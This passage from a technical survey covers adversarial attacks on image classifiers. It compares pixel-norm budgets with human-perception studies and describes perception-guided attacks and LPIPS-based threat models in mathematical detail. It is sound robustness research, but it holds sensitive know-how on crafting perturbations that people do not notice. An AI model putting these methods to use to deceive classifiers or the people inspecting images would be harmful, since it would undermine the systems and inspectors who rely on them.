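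If a norm matched human perception, all the just-noticeable changes to a photograph would have the same norm. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), an earlier paper on the same experiment, uses this to test every p-norm at once. Two of the changes to the cat picture each shifted 288 red values by a uniform amount, so when that amount was the same for both, their norms were equal for every p. The median participant noticed the change at 37 levels when the values lay around the cat's eyes but at 62 when they were scattered, a difference that no choice of p can account for.

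Another comparison from the same paper shows that adversarial noise is easier to see than a smoother change. On the macaw, participants noticed the PGD pattern at a median L2 norm of 1,049 levels, or about 2 levels per value. When every value moved towards mid-grey by the same amount, which lowers the contrast of the whole picture, they noticed the change only at 4,402, or 8.5 levels per value.

To put a number on the mismatch, Sen and colleagues divided the largest just-noticeable distance for each photograph by the smallest:

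$$\hat{\kappa}(d) = \frac{\max_{v} \; d(x_0 + a_v v,\; x_0)}{\min_{v} \; d(x_0 + a_v v,\; x_0)}$$

Here x₀ is the original, v is one of the ten directions, aᵥ is the strength at which people notice the change and d is the distance under test. A perfect measure would score 1. These are the ratios when the researchers took the median threshold and left out the trials in which participants gave up:

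| Photograph | L1 | L2 | L3 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 73,853 | 142.6 | 17.8 | 14.0 |
| Macaw | 499,559 | 95.7 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
| Cat | 46,460 | 89.7 | 11.2 | 14.0 |

The very large L1 ratios depend heavily on the choice of directions. A change to a single value could reach an L1 norm of at most 128 levels before participants gave up, while a faint change to every value has an L1 norm of more than two million. About half of the thresholds for single-value changes are missing because participants never saw the change. A second estimate counts those thresholds as infinite and uses the lower quartile of all participants instead of the median. With this estimate, the best norm for each photograph has a ratio of 17.1 for the panda, 5.7 for the macaw and 7.6 for the cat.

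Replacing the norm with a more complex measure did not help. The ratios were in the hundreds for distances between a network's features and above 11,000 for SSIM, a score that compares local structure.

### Two kinds of error

A budget can fail to match human perception in two ways. Sen and colleagues call an image a "type I error" if it exceeds the budget but people cannot tell it from the original, and a "type II error" if it is within the budget but people can tell the difference.

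The cat photograph provides an example of a type I error. One perturbation direction changes all three colour channels in a central rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels. Participants did not notice the change until it reached 35 levels, but Inception V3 classified the cat as a lynx from 20 levels upwards. An L∞ budget of 8/255 excludes all the pictures between 20 and 35 levels, so a robustness test at that budget would miss them even though they fool the network and look unaltered to people.

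The FGSM change to the panda is a type II error, because participants noticed it at 4 levels, half of the usual budget. No single L∞ budget is right for both the panda and the cat. Lowering the budget to 4/255 would fix the panda case but exclude even more changes like the one to the cat, and raising it to 35/255 would admit the cat pictures along with very visible noise.

How much each error matters in practice depends on the attacker. Sen and colleagues argue that type II errors lead defenders to waste effort on fictitious threats, since an inspector would catch these images. This argument holds only if somebody inspects the images, and Gilmer and colleagues found few real attackers who have to pass such a check. Type I errors matter with or without an inspector, because a model that withstands every change within the limit may still fail on an image that nobody would question.

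Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, found such images by using a person's judgment instead of the norm. They generate a set of candidates, ask someone to pick those closest to the original, and build the next set from those picks. Even on networks trained to withstand L∞ changes, this search produced adversarial examples that they describe as perceptually indistinguishable from the originals.

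Sen and colleagues acknowledge that three photographs are a small sample and that their experiment does not identify a correct measure. Their participants also saw the original first, knew that a change was coming and watched it grow, so they probably noticed it earlier than a real inspector would, who may see only the altered picture. They used their own screens at unknown brightness and distance, so an attack should not treat a threshold of 4 or 35 levels as a constant. The comparison between directions is more reliable, because the same people judged all of them on the same equipment. With only ten directions, the ratios can only underestimate the true mismatch.

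### How visible the usual budgets are

Two recent papers report how often people detect perturbations at the standard L∞ budgets. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, add noise to photographs of faces to stop others from training image generators on them. At each budget, they showed 26 volunteers 30 pairs of faces, each with the original beside the altered version. Volunteers could choose either picture as the altered one or answer that both were the same. The volunteers correctly identified the altered picture in 35% of trials at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

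Xu and colleagues treat 35% as chance because there were three possible answers, and conclude that the noise is indistinguishable at 4/255. But "both the same" was never correct, so volunteers who saw no difference would score 0% if they said so and 50% if they always guessed between the two pictures. Without the number of "same" answers, the detection rate could be anywhere from 0%, if volunteers often guessed, to 35%, if they never did. By the same reasoning, it was between about 22% and 61% at 8/255, and between 77% and 88% at 16/255. At 16/255, volunteers therefore spotted the noise in most pairs even by the lower estimate. Faces are a demanding test because smooth skin masks little noise.

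Perturbations are harder to detect without the original image for comparison. Zhao and colleagues altered half of a set of 50 photographs with their attack, then showed participants all 50 in random order and asked whether each was clean or perturbed. At 16/255, participants identified 42% of the perturbed photographs and wrongly called 2% of the clean ones perturbed. At 8/255, the rates were 27.4% and 6.9%.

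Participants were reluctant to call a picture perturbed. Half of the pictures were altered, but participants called only about 22% of them perturbed at 16/255 and 17% at 8/255. Some of the pictures they called clean may have looked slightly odd to them, so a test that made them choose between two pictures might well have produced a higher detection rate.

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared four attacks, each with a budget of 16/255. Ten participants each saw 40 pictures, ten from each attack, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. The table also gives the average size of the changes, converted from the norms that the paper reports per pixel value.

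| Attack | Share of pictures picked | Mean change | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 13.8 levels | 14.5 levels |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 15.3 levels | 15.6 levels |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 9.9 levels | 11.2 levels |
| M-Attack | 30% | 7.9 levels | 9.4 levels |

The percentages only measure how visible the attacks were relative to each other. The researchers told participants that exactly half of the pictures were perturbed, although all of them were, so the four rates had to average 50%. If a cruder attack replaced AnyAttack, the other three could get lower rates even if their pictures stayed the same. The 30% for M-Attack therefore does not mean that 70% of its pictures would pass as clean.

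All four attacks had the same L∞ limit, yet participants picked AnyAttack's pictures almost three times as often as M-Attack's. Differences in L1 and L2 explain part of this, since the two attacks with smaller average changes were the least conspicuous. But they don't explain why AnyAttack stood out more than SSA-CWA, which made larger changes by both measures. With ten participants, the two-point gap between M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 is too small to be meaningful.

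### Why researchers still use norms

Norms remain standard because they are quick to compute, reproducible and mathematically convenient. An attack may have to check the size of a perturbation thousands of times, and computing a norm takes a single pass over the pixel values. In the human-guided search by Salamati and colleagues, a person had to answer about ten questions for each adversarial example, even on very small images. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 images would require about 100,000 answers.

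Two laboratories with the same pair of files will compute the same norm, because the result does not depend on a screen, a group of participants or the version of a neural network. Researchers can therefore compare attacks under one rule and run some simple checks on them. Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a good attack should never succeed less often when its budget grows. At 128/255, an attack can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier can label better than by guessing, so if a model still seems accurate at that budget, the attack is faulty.

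Finally, norms make it possible to certify a model, which means proving that no perturbation within the budget changes its output. Failed attacks cannot prove this, since a better attack might succeed. The proof is short for a linear classifier. Suppose that, for an image x, its score for "cat" exceeds its score for "dog" by w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one for each pixel value. A perturbation with an L∞ norm of at most ε can reduce this difference by no more than ε‖w‖₁, and one with an L2 norm of at most ε can reduce it by no more than ε‖w‖₂. If the difference is larger than the bound for the chosen norm, no perturbation within the budget can raise the score for "dog" above the score for "cat".

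Neural networks need more work. One approach calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every feature value the budget allows. Another, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of the image with added Gaussian noise and returns the most common label. If a noisy copy receives that label with a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

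$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Researchers estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee comes with a stated confidence level.

With σ at 0.25 and p at 0.99, R is about 0.58. A perturbation with that L2 norm changes each value by about 0.4 levels if it is spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, which is far too little for a person to see. If it is concentrated in a single grey pixel, it changes that pixel by 85 levels. The guarantee covers both of these and every other perturbation with an L2 norm of R or less. No such formula describes the set of all changes that people would miss, so that set cannot replace the norm in these proofs.

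## Placing pixel changes where people notice them least

Several attacks edit pixels directly but replace the pixel norm with a rule based on human vision. The rule allows larger changes where people are unlikely to see them and keeps them small elsewhere.

Most of these attacks date from 2018 to 2022. Their success rates were measured on classifiers of that time and are now out of date, but the methods remain reference points. *DASH* (2025), which proposes a "meta-attack", describes three of the attacks when it discusses those designed around perception.

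### From the sky into the grass

Take a greyscale patch that is half sky and half grass, both of roughly mid-grey brightness. The standard deviation of neighbouring pixels is 2 levels in the sky and 20 in the grass. One attack moves every pixel up or down by 8 levels. Another makes the same total squared change, but moves each pixel by an amount proportional to the local standard deviation, δ = kσ. The mean squared change is 64 in both cases, so

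$$k^2 \cdot \frac{2^2 + 20^2}{2} = 64, \qquad k \approx 0.56$$

| | Sky | Grass | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even change | 8 levels | 8 levels | 30 dB |
| Proportional change | 1.1 levels | 11.3 levels | 30 dB |
| Visibility threshold | 3 levels | about 14 levels | – |

The thresholds come from the compression model that Wang and colleagues borrowed, applied to a smooth wall and to foliage of the same brightness. The even change is nearly three times the threshold in the sky, while the proportional change stays below the threshold everywhere. An L∞ budget of 8/255 would still allow the even change, which is visible, and rule out the proportional one.

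However, moving the noise weakens the attack. If the loss is equally sensitive to every pixel, its rise depends on the average size of the change, which drops from 8 levels to 6.2. To compensate, the attacker has to scale the whole perturbation up by 29%, which raises the change in the grass to 14.5 levels, just over the threshold.

Karli, Sen and Temizel (2022), in *Improving Perceptual Quality of Adversarial Images Using Perceptual Distance Minimization*, found the same trade-off in real attacks. After each step they multiply the perturbation by a map of local variation, and they adjust the attack's strength until its success rate matches that of the unweighted version. For BIM attacks on ResNet-50 at a 70% success rate, weighting raised the L2 norm by 29%, from 0.38 to 0.49. It lowered LPIPS, a distance computed from a network's features and calibrated on human judgements of similarity,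 by a quarter.

Weighting helps less when there is less noise to move. The Carlini and Wagner attack already makes very small changes, and when Karli and colleagues applied weighting to it in attacks on Inception V3, LPIPS did not improve. They also show pictures of an umbrella and a flag for which weighting did little. Objects like these often have large plain surfaces, which would leave few textured pixels to hide noise in.

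### Telling texture from edges

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, proposed an early version of this weighting. They take the standard deviation SD of each pixel and its eight neighbours, and divide the pixel's change by it:

$$D = \sum_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{SD(x_i)}$$

The attack is targeted, and tries to widen the gap between the probability of the target class and the highest probability of any other class. It repeats three steps until D reaches a limit:

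1. Compute how fast the gap grows as each pixel value changes.
2. Multiply that rate by the pixel's SD, and rank the pixels by the result.
3. Move the top 20 by 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale.

For CIFAR-10, the limit is 70. At an SD of 0.1, each change to a single pixel counts 0.1 toward the limit, which therefore allows 700 changes, or 35 rounds. The same pixel can be selected in every round, which would leave a conspicuous speck. The formula also fails where all nine pixels are equal, as in the black background of an MNIST digit, because the SD is then zero.

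Luo and colleagues tested their attack on an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network they had trained themselves. Their images had an average D of 52, compared with 92 for an attack that changes a few pixels as much as possible. But their attack is designed to keep D low, so the low value shows only that it worked as designed. There is better evidence that the widened gap makes the images durable. Under heavy Gaussian noise, 62% of their images kept the target label, compared with 21.5% of those from iterative FGSM.

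High variance does not always mean texture. The SD is also large along the clean edge between a window frame and a wall, where a single wrong pixel breaks the line. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, therefore measure variation separately along the horizontal and vertical axes, each time from a pixel and its two neighbours, and use the smaller value:

$$\sigma_{ij} = \sqrt{\min\left(\sigma_{ij}^{(x)}, \sigma_{ij}^{(y)}\right)}, \qquad x'_{ij} = (1 + \lambda_i \sigma_{ij})\, x_{ij}, \qquad |\lambda_i| \le \kappa$$

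Here i is the pixel and j the colour channel. Along a vertical edge the values do not vary from top to bottom, so σ is zero and the pixel cannot change. All three channels share one λ, so the pixel becomes lighter or darker but keeps roughly the same colour. The attack can also change at most a set number of pixels.

For CIFAR-10, κ is 0.4, so a pixel with a value of 0.5 and a variation of 0.04 can move by 0.5 × 0.4 × √0.04, or about 10 levels. Unfortunately, the square root allows changes much larger than the variation in areas that are almost flat. If a sky pixel has a value of 0.7 and sensor noise produces a variation of only 0.0025, which is less than one level, the pixel can still move by about 3.6 levels, roughly the visibility threshold.

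These limits make the attack much weaker. When Croce and Hein let their search method change ten pixels to any colour, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified only 2.2% of images correctly. Under the limits above, the network's accuracy was 52.4%, even though the same method could change up to 100 pixels. A gradient-based version lowered this to 27.6%, but it always changed all 100 pixels. The unrestricted version leaves bright dots, and the version with the same limit for every pixel leaves marks in plain backgrounds. Croce and Hein call the changes made under their own limits imperceptible, based on example pictures.

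Quan and colleagues treat edges in almost the opposite way. Their filter sorts pixels into smooth areas, edges and textures, and assigns each group a weight M:

$$\mathrm{PFFL} = \|M \odot (x - x')\|_2^2$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The weights are 1 for smooth areas, 0.3 for edges and 0.5 for textures, so for the same penalty, an edge pixel can change 3.3 times as much as a smooth one, and a textured pixel twice as much. Neither paper tests its treatment of edges separately on people. Vision research gives some support to both treatments, because an edge masks small changes beside it, but a break in a straight line is easy to see.

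Quan and colleagues designed the loss for an attacker who sees only the model's top label. The attack starts from a picture of the target class and works towards the original, so the number of queries determines how much of the starting picture remains. On ResNet-50, after 12,000 queries with one search method, the weighted loss gave a median score of 0.83 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which 1 is a perfect match. An L2 objective gave 0.66, with almost the same PSNR. With a second search method, the weighted loss raised SSIM from 0.55 to 0.80 but lowered PSNR by about 2 dB.

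### Measuring differences in colour

Texture weights do not distinguish between a pixel that becomes lighter and one that becomes greener. Zhao, Liu and Larson replaced the L2 penalty in the Carlini and Wagner attack with CIEDE2000, a formula that manufacturers use to check the colours of displays and printed materials. According to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), this let them make larger changes that were still imperceptible, and the images transferred better to other models.

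CIEDE2000 starts from the CIELAB colour space, which describes a colour by its lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. Equal distances in this space correspond roughly to equal perceived differences. The formula then corrects the remaining errors:

$$\Delta E = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L}{S_L}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta C}{S_C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta H}{S_H}\right)^2 + R_T \frac{\Delta C}{S_C} \frac{\Delta H}{S_H}}$$

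ΔL, ΔC and ΔH are the differences in lightness, colourfulness and hue, and the R term corrects the result for blues. The divisors S reflect how well people tell colours apart in each region. S_C, for example, is 1 for grey and 3.7 for a vivid colour with a colourfulness of 60, so an attack can change a red car's colourfulness far more than a concrete wall's.

*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a rough guide to the values. People cannot see a colour difference below 1, must look closely to see one between 1 and 2, and notice one between 2 and 10 at a glance. Above 10, they see two different colours.

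Raising all three channels of a mid-grey pixel by 8 levels produces a CIEDE2000 colour difference of about 2.9. Raising green by 8 and lowering red and blue by 8 produces a difference of about 11, although both changes have the same size in every pixel norm. A limit on CIEDE2000 therefore suppresses the coloured speckle that sign steps produce.

The formula compares colours one pixel at a time, as if each pixel were a large uniform patch. It therefore overstates how visible fine colour noise is, because the eye blurs such noise together. It also penalises a faint tint over a whole wall no more than the same changes scattered across the picture, even though people are most sensitive to coarse colour patterns, so the typical fault is a soft colour cast.

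CIEDE2000 is also awkward to optimise because its corrections require complicated non-convex calculations that slow each attack. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) therefore uses straight-line distance in CIELAB.

### Shifting hue and saturation

Another way to avoid speckle is to recolour the whole picture. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018), Hosseini and Poovendran convert the image to HSV, which describes each pixel by its hue, its saturation and a "value" equal to the largest of its red, green and blue levels. They add one random amount to every hue and another to every saturation, and leave the value unchanged. The attack needs no gradient because it can keep drawing new random amounts until the model makes a mistake.

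Outlines and textures mostly survive, so the picture doesn't look grainy. But the colour change has no size limit, so it can produce a blue strawberry or a green face. Brightness can also change, because HSV value is not luminance. Turning pure green into pure blue keeps the value at 255, but luminance falls from about 72% of white to 7%.

Adding saturation can also spoil neutral areas. Grey has no hue, but software normally records its hue as zero, so adding saturation gives every grey wall and road the same tint. Pixels that are almost grey have nearly arbitrary hues, so raising their saturation can turn faint noise into coloured blotches.

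Later attacks made the recolouring more selective. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) describes ReColorAdv, which applies one function to all pixels of the same colour in a colour space closer to human perception, and ColorFool, which mainly recolours kinds of object whose colour people care less about. *Natural Color Fool* chooses colours from a library of colour distributions and refines the choice with the gradient of a substitute model. All of these are unrestricted attacks, and only human raters can judge whether the new colours look plausible. Fazlija and colleagues tested the original hue and saturation attack with human raters, using settings chosen to fool ResNet-50.

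### Fine detail and broad patterns

At normal viewing distances, people see very fine patterns poorly. An attack can use this by separating an image into coarse and fine parts and changing only the fine ones. SSAH, from *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022), does so with a wavelet transform. In the simplest version of this transform, the coarse part of a 2-by-2 block is its average, and the fine part is whatever the average leaves out. The attack adds a penalty for changes to the coarse part:

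$$\min_{x'} \; L_{attack}(x') + \lambda \, \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|$$

The function φ keeps only the coarse part of the image, which is the average of each four-pixel block. Changes of +8, −8, −8 and +8 in a block average to zero, so they incur no penalty, while four changes of +8 raise the average by 8 and incur the full penalty.

The paper compares SSAH with the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) and with PerC-AL, a colour-distance attack, on ImageNet. The last two columns give the change to the coarse part and the total CIEDE2000 difference.

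| Attack | Success rate | Coarse change | Colour difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 99.3% | 0.67 | 152.5 |
| PerC-AL | 98.8% | 1.59 | 90.6 |
| SSAH | 98.0% | 0.06 | 124.3 |

SSAH and PerC-AL each score best on the measure they optimise. PerC-AL makes the largest coarse change of the three, which is consistent with its tendency to produce soft tints. The differences may not matter much to a viewer. If the colour totals are root sums of squares over 224-by-224 images, the colour change is about 0.4 to 0.7 per pixel, and all three attacks would on average stay below the visible limit of 1.

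SSAH does not account for masking, so it can add fine grain to the sky as well as to the grass. The grain is fine only relative to the pixel grid and becomes coarse enough to see when someone enlarges the picture, so CIFAR-10 images are a poor test case for this method.

AdvDrop removes detail from an image instead of adding it. It uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which represents a block of pixels as a weighted sum of striped patterns, from coarse to fine. According to *DASH*, the attack drops fine patterns that people cannot perceive. It is weaker on textures such as grass and fur, which consist largely of fine patterns and turn smooth if the attack removes too many. The borders between neighbouring blocks can also become visible if the blocks lose different patterns.

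Wang and colleagues set a separate limit on the change to each DCT coefficient by multiplying two factors, one for people's sensitivity to that frequency and one for masking by the contrast already in the block. They report an average black-box success rate more than 10% above that of the baseline attacks at comparable visual quality.

Some black-box attacks have a reason to put changes where people notice them more. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that kept its perturbations to low frequencies to reduce the number of queries to the target model. This made the pictures markedly worse.

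### Structural similarity as a limit

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares two images one small window at a time. For a window x and its altered version x′, it multiplies three factors:

$$l = 1 - \frac{(\mu' - \mu)^2}{\mu'^2 + \mu^2 + C_1}, \quad c = 1 - \frac{(\sigma' - \sigma)^2}{\sigma'^2 + \sigma^2 + C_2}, \quad s = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, x') + C_3}{\sigma\sigma' + C_3}$$

The first compares the mean brightness μ, and the second compares the contrast, measured by the standard deviation σ. A prime marks the values of the altered window. The third compares structure through the covariance, which is high when the two windows are light and dark in the same places. The constants prevent division by very small numbers. On the 0-to-255 scale, the usual values are C₁ = 2.55², C₂ = 7.65² and C₃ = C₂/2. The score for the image is the average over all windows and, for colour images,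 over the three channels.

SSIM has a kind of masking built in because the window's contrast appears in its denominators. The table applies SSIM to the patch of sky and grass, assuming that the noise is unrelated to the picture and that the mean is 128. All three changes have a PSNR of 30 dB.

| Change | Sky | Grass | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels of noise everywhere | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
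| Noise in proportion to σ | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Every pixel raised by 8 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

As the last row shows, SSIM barely changes when the mean shifts, and an attack can exploit this. Raising red by 8 levels and lowering blue by 8 tints the whole patch, but the score is still about 0.999. When Quan and colleagues used SSIM as an attack's only objective, the images had obvious unwanted patterns and poor PSNR.

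Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021), in *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, turned SSIM into a limit that a solver can handle exactly. SSIM is not convex, which means that a search can get stuck in a poor solution. They therefore split it into a brightness term and a combined term for contrast and structure. They fix the mean μ of the image and require the second term to be at least 1 − ε². With η = 1/(1 − ε²), this requirement describes a sphere:

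$$\|(x' - \mu) - \eta(x - \mu)\|^2 \le (\eta^2 - 1)\|x - \mu\|^2 + \eta\,\epsilon^2 C_2$$

The sphere is centred on a copy of the original image with slightly more contrast, and its radius grows with the original's contrast. The paper prints η² where the algebra gives η² − 1. When ε is zero, the printed version would still allow a change as large as the original's contrast, so implementations need the corrected term.

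If the loss is close to linear, the best point on the sphere lies in the direction of the gradient, and a single formula gives that point. The attack repeats this step until the label changes. Pochimireddy and colleagues note that the step resembles an ordinary L2 step. The direction is the same because the formula treats the whole image as one window. The formula sets the size of the change according to the picture's contrast, but does not move noise from the sky into the grass.

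Against MobileNetV2 on ImageNet, the method succeeded on every image at an average SSIM of 0.998, while PGD succeeded on 97.6% with an L2 limit and 92.3% with an L∞ limit. At an average PSNR of 65 dB, the method succeeded on nearly 100%, compared with 74.5% for L2 PGD and 49.4% for L∞ PGD. But 65 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.14 levels on the 0–255 scale, and saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase most changes of that size. Any iterative attack can also keep its perturbation small by stopping at the first success.

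In *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, Hameed and György (2021) ran a harder test by attacking a robust MNIST model. PGD within its usual perturbation budget succeeded on 7% of images, and their SSIM attack succeeded on almost all. The elastic net attack, which penalises L1 and L2 together, succeeded on 100% but destroyed some digits. In one case, two altered versions of a 3 had nearly identical L1, L2 and L∞ norms. The version from the elastic net attack had an SSIM of 0.39 and was almost unrecognisable, while the one refined with SSIM scored 0.58 and was easy to read.

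Hameed and György found that the SSIM attack broke all three robust models they tried on CIFAR-10. An SSIM score of about 0.7 was enough to keep the class recognisable, but they could still see changes in images that scored 0.95 or more. An SSIM limit is therefore better evidence that the label still fits than that the change is invisible. They also improved existing attacks such as PGD, with little extra computation, by keeping the successful image with the highest SSIM from any step instead of the image from the last step. When they required a score of at least 0.8, this raised the success rate by about 6 to 11%.

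### Moving pixels instead of recolouring them

Shifting a black-white boundary by one pixel produces a large L2 norm and a change that is hard to notice. Xiao and colleagues built an attack on this effect in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018). Each pixel i at position (u, v) in the new image takes its colour from a slightly different position in the original, (u + Δuᵢ, v + Δvᵢ). If that position falls between pixels, the attack blends the four nearest ones. Blending makes the result change smoothly with the displacements, so the attack can follow a gradient. It minimises

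$$L_{adv} + \tau \sum_i \sum_{j \in N(i)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_i - \Delta u_j)^2 + (\Delta v_i - \Delta v_j)^2}$$

The first term falls as the model moves towards a wrong answer. The second grows with the difference between each pixel's displacement and those of its neighbours N(i), so it discourages abrupt distortion but adds no penalty when the entire picture shifts by the same amount.

A warp has almost no effect on a clear sky, because neighbouring pixels have the same colour. Shifting a sharp boundary between black and white by half a pixel turns the nearest pixels mid-grey. This changes them by about 127 levels, but a viewer sees slight softness at most. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), participants in a human study judged warped images closer to their originals than images made with FGSM or the Carlini and Wagner attack.

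Warps are most visible where people know what shape to expect. A window frame becomes wavy, letters bend, and a face can look subtly wrong. Blending also blurs fine texture.

Several later attacks restrict the warp. *SSTA* (2023) applies it only to a salient region, and *STBA* (2024) only to the fine detail. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) warps only the colour information. This is sensible because people see fine colour detail less well than fine brightness detail.

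### Which facts about vision each method uses

| Method | Uses | Ignores | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture weighting | masking | colour, size of the pattern | specks on edges |
| CIEDE2000 | perceived colour difference | masking, size of the pattern | soft colour cast |
| Hue and saturation shift | objects stay recognisable in other colours | expected colours, luminance | unnatural colours |
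| SSAH | weak sensitivity to fine detail | masking, enlargement | grain in flat areas |
| AdvDrop | weak sensitivity to fine detail | importance of texture | smeared texture |
| SSIM limit | masking, local structure | colour, shifts in the mean | tint |
| Spatial warp | tolerance for small displacements | straight lines, lettering | wavy shapes |

Limits can be combined to cover each other's gaps. A colour distance suppresses the tints that SSIM misses, and a texture weight keeps fine grain out of smooth areas such as the sky. The model that Wang and colleagues use accounts for masking and brightness, but it works on a greyscale copy of the picture and gives all three colour channels the same limit, so a perturbation within that limit can still turn a grey wall green.

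## Limiting the change with a learned perceptual distance

Each rule in the last section relies on one or two facts about vision. A learned perceptual distance instead compares the features that a neural network computes from the original and perturbed images. The best known is learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018).

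### How LPIPS compares two images

LPIPS passes both images through the same convolutional network and reads off the features at several layers. Each layer's output is a grid of positions with a list of numbers at each one. Every number in the list belongs to a different filter, or channel. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide each list by its L2 norm, so that its length is 1.
2. Subtract the altered image's list from the original's at the same position.
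3. Multiply each difference by a weight for its channel, then add up the squares.
4. Average the result over all positions in the layer, and add the layers together.

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{i=1}^{N_l} \left\| w_l \odot (\hat{y}_{li} - \hat{y}'_{li}) \right\|_2^2$$

Here l is the layer, i is one of its N positions, ŷ is a normalised list of features and w holds the channel weights.

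Suppose a layer has two channels, and at some position the original image gives (3, 4) and the altered image gives (4, 3). The normalised lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With both weights at 1, the position contributes 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. Halving the first weight lowers this to 0.05. If the altered image gives (6, 8) instead, the contribution is zero, because normalising keeps only the proportions between channels.

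### Fitting the weights to human choices

Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements to set the weights, in a dataset called BAPPS. People saw a 64 by 64 pixel patch and two distorted copies, and chose the copy closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, small shifts, colour changes, compression and the output of image-processing networks.

The researchers kept the feature network fixed and computed the distance from the original to each copy. A small second network used the two distances to predict the probability that people would choose one copy over the other. Training then adjusted the channel weights and the small network so that the predictions matched people's choices more closely. It reset any negative weight to zero, since a larger difference in a feature should never make two images count as more alike. With AlexNet, an early convolutional network,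 about half of the 1,152 weights were zero after training.

The AlexNet version of LPIPS agreed with 69.8% of people's individual answers across six test sets, compared with 63.2% for L2 and 63.1% for SSIM. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, although a metric that always sided with the majority could score higher. AlexNet scored 68.9% with equal weights, so most of the improvement comes from the features themselves. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) also found LPIPS a good stand-in for human annotators on two similarity tasks.

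These tests did not include adversarial perturbations. They mostly asked which of two damaged patches looked worse, rather than whether anyone would notice the damage. Zhang and colleagues also ran a second test, in which people saw two patches for one second each and said whether they were the same. Metrics that did well on the first test generally did well on this one too.

### From a distance to a threat model

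A threat model is the set of changes that a defender assumes an attacker can make. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, start from the set they would ideally use. Let d* be the true perceptual distance, meaning how different two images look to people. A change is imperceptible if d* stays below a threshold, which may vary from image to image. Nobody can compute d*, so they substitute LPIPS and call the result the neural perceptual threat model. It contains every x′ for which

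$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

The function φ divides each layer's normalised features by the square root of the layer's number of positions, then joins them all into one long list. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the fitted weights, so their distance is the square root of the earlier formula with every weight set to 1. Their budget of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a value of 0.25 in that formula. An LPIPS value means little unless the paper also gives the version and the network.

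An attack is "self-bounded" if the classifier under attack also measures the distance, and "externally bounded" if a separate network does.

### Staying inside an LPIPS budget

Projection is easy for L∞ and L2 because their budgets have simple shapes in pixel space, a cube and a ball. An LPIPS budget is a ball in feature space, but the images whose features fall inside it form an irregular, non-convex region in pixel space, and no formula gives the nearest point in that region.

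Choosing a step is also harder. For a short step δ, the features change by roughly Jδ, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) records how fast each feature changes with each pixel value. The step that raises the loss most for a feature change of size η is

$$\delta^* = \eta \, \frac{(J^\top J)^{-1} \nabla L}{\|J (J^\top J)^{-1} \nabla L\|_2}$$

This step moves further than an ordinary L2 step in directions that barely change the features. For a 224-by-224 colour image, JᵀJ has nearly 23 billion entries, so it is far too large to invert directly.

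Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD), one of two attacks from Laidlaw and colleagues, approximates the step with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which multiplies JᵀJ by a vector without writing out the matrix. If the image exceeds the distance budget, the attack moves it in the direction that reduces the distance fastest until it is back within the budget, usually in two or three steps. A simpler way to bring the image back is to search along the straight line between it and the original, halving the interval ten times.

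The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) replaces the hard limit with a penalty:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'), y) - \lambda \max(0,\; d(x, x') - \epsilon)$$

The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows in proportion to the excess outside it. The attack begins with λ at 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever a round of optimisation ends outside the budget. After five rounds, it projects any image still outside the budget back into it.

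The choice of network used to compute the distance strongly affects the measured robustness. LPA reduced the accuracy of one robust ResNet-50 to between 2.4% and 4.2% when the distance came from AlexNet, but only to between 39.6% and 53.8% when it came from the classifier itself. The budgets were roughly equivalent, since AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice as large and its budget was doubled to match. A likely reason for the gap is that a classifier computes its answer from its own features, so an attack that can barely change those features has little room to change the answer. A self-bounded test, in which the classifier's own features define the distance, can therefore make a model look much more robust than it is.

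### Whether people notice the changes

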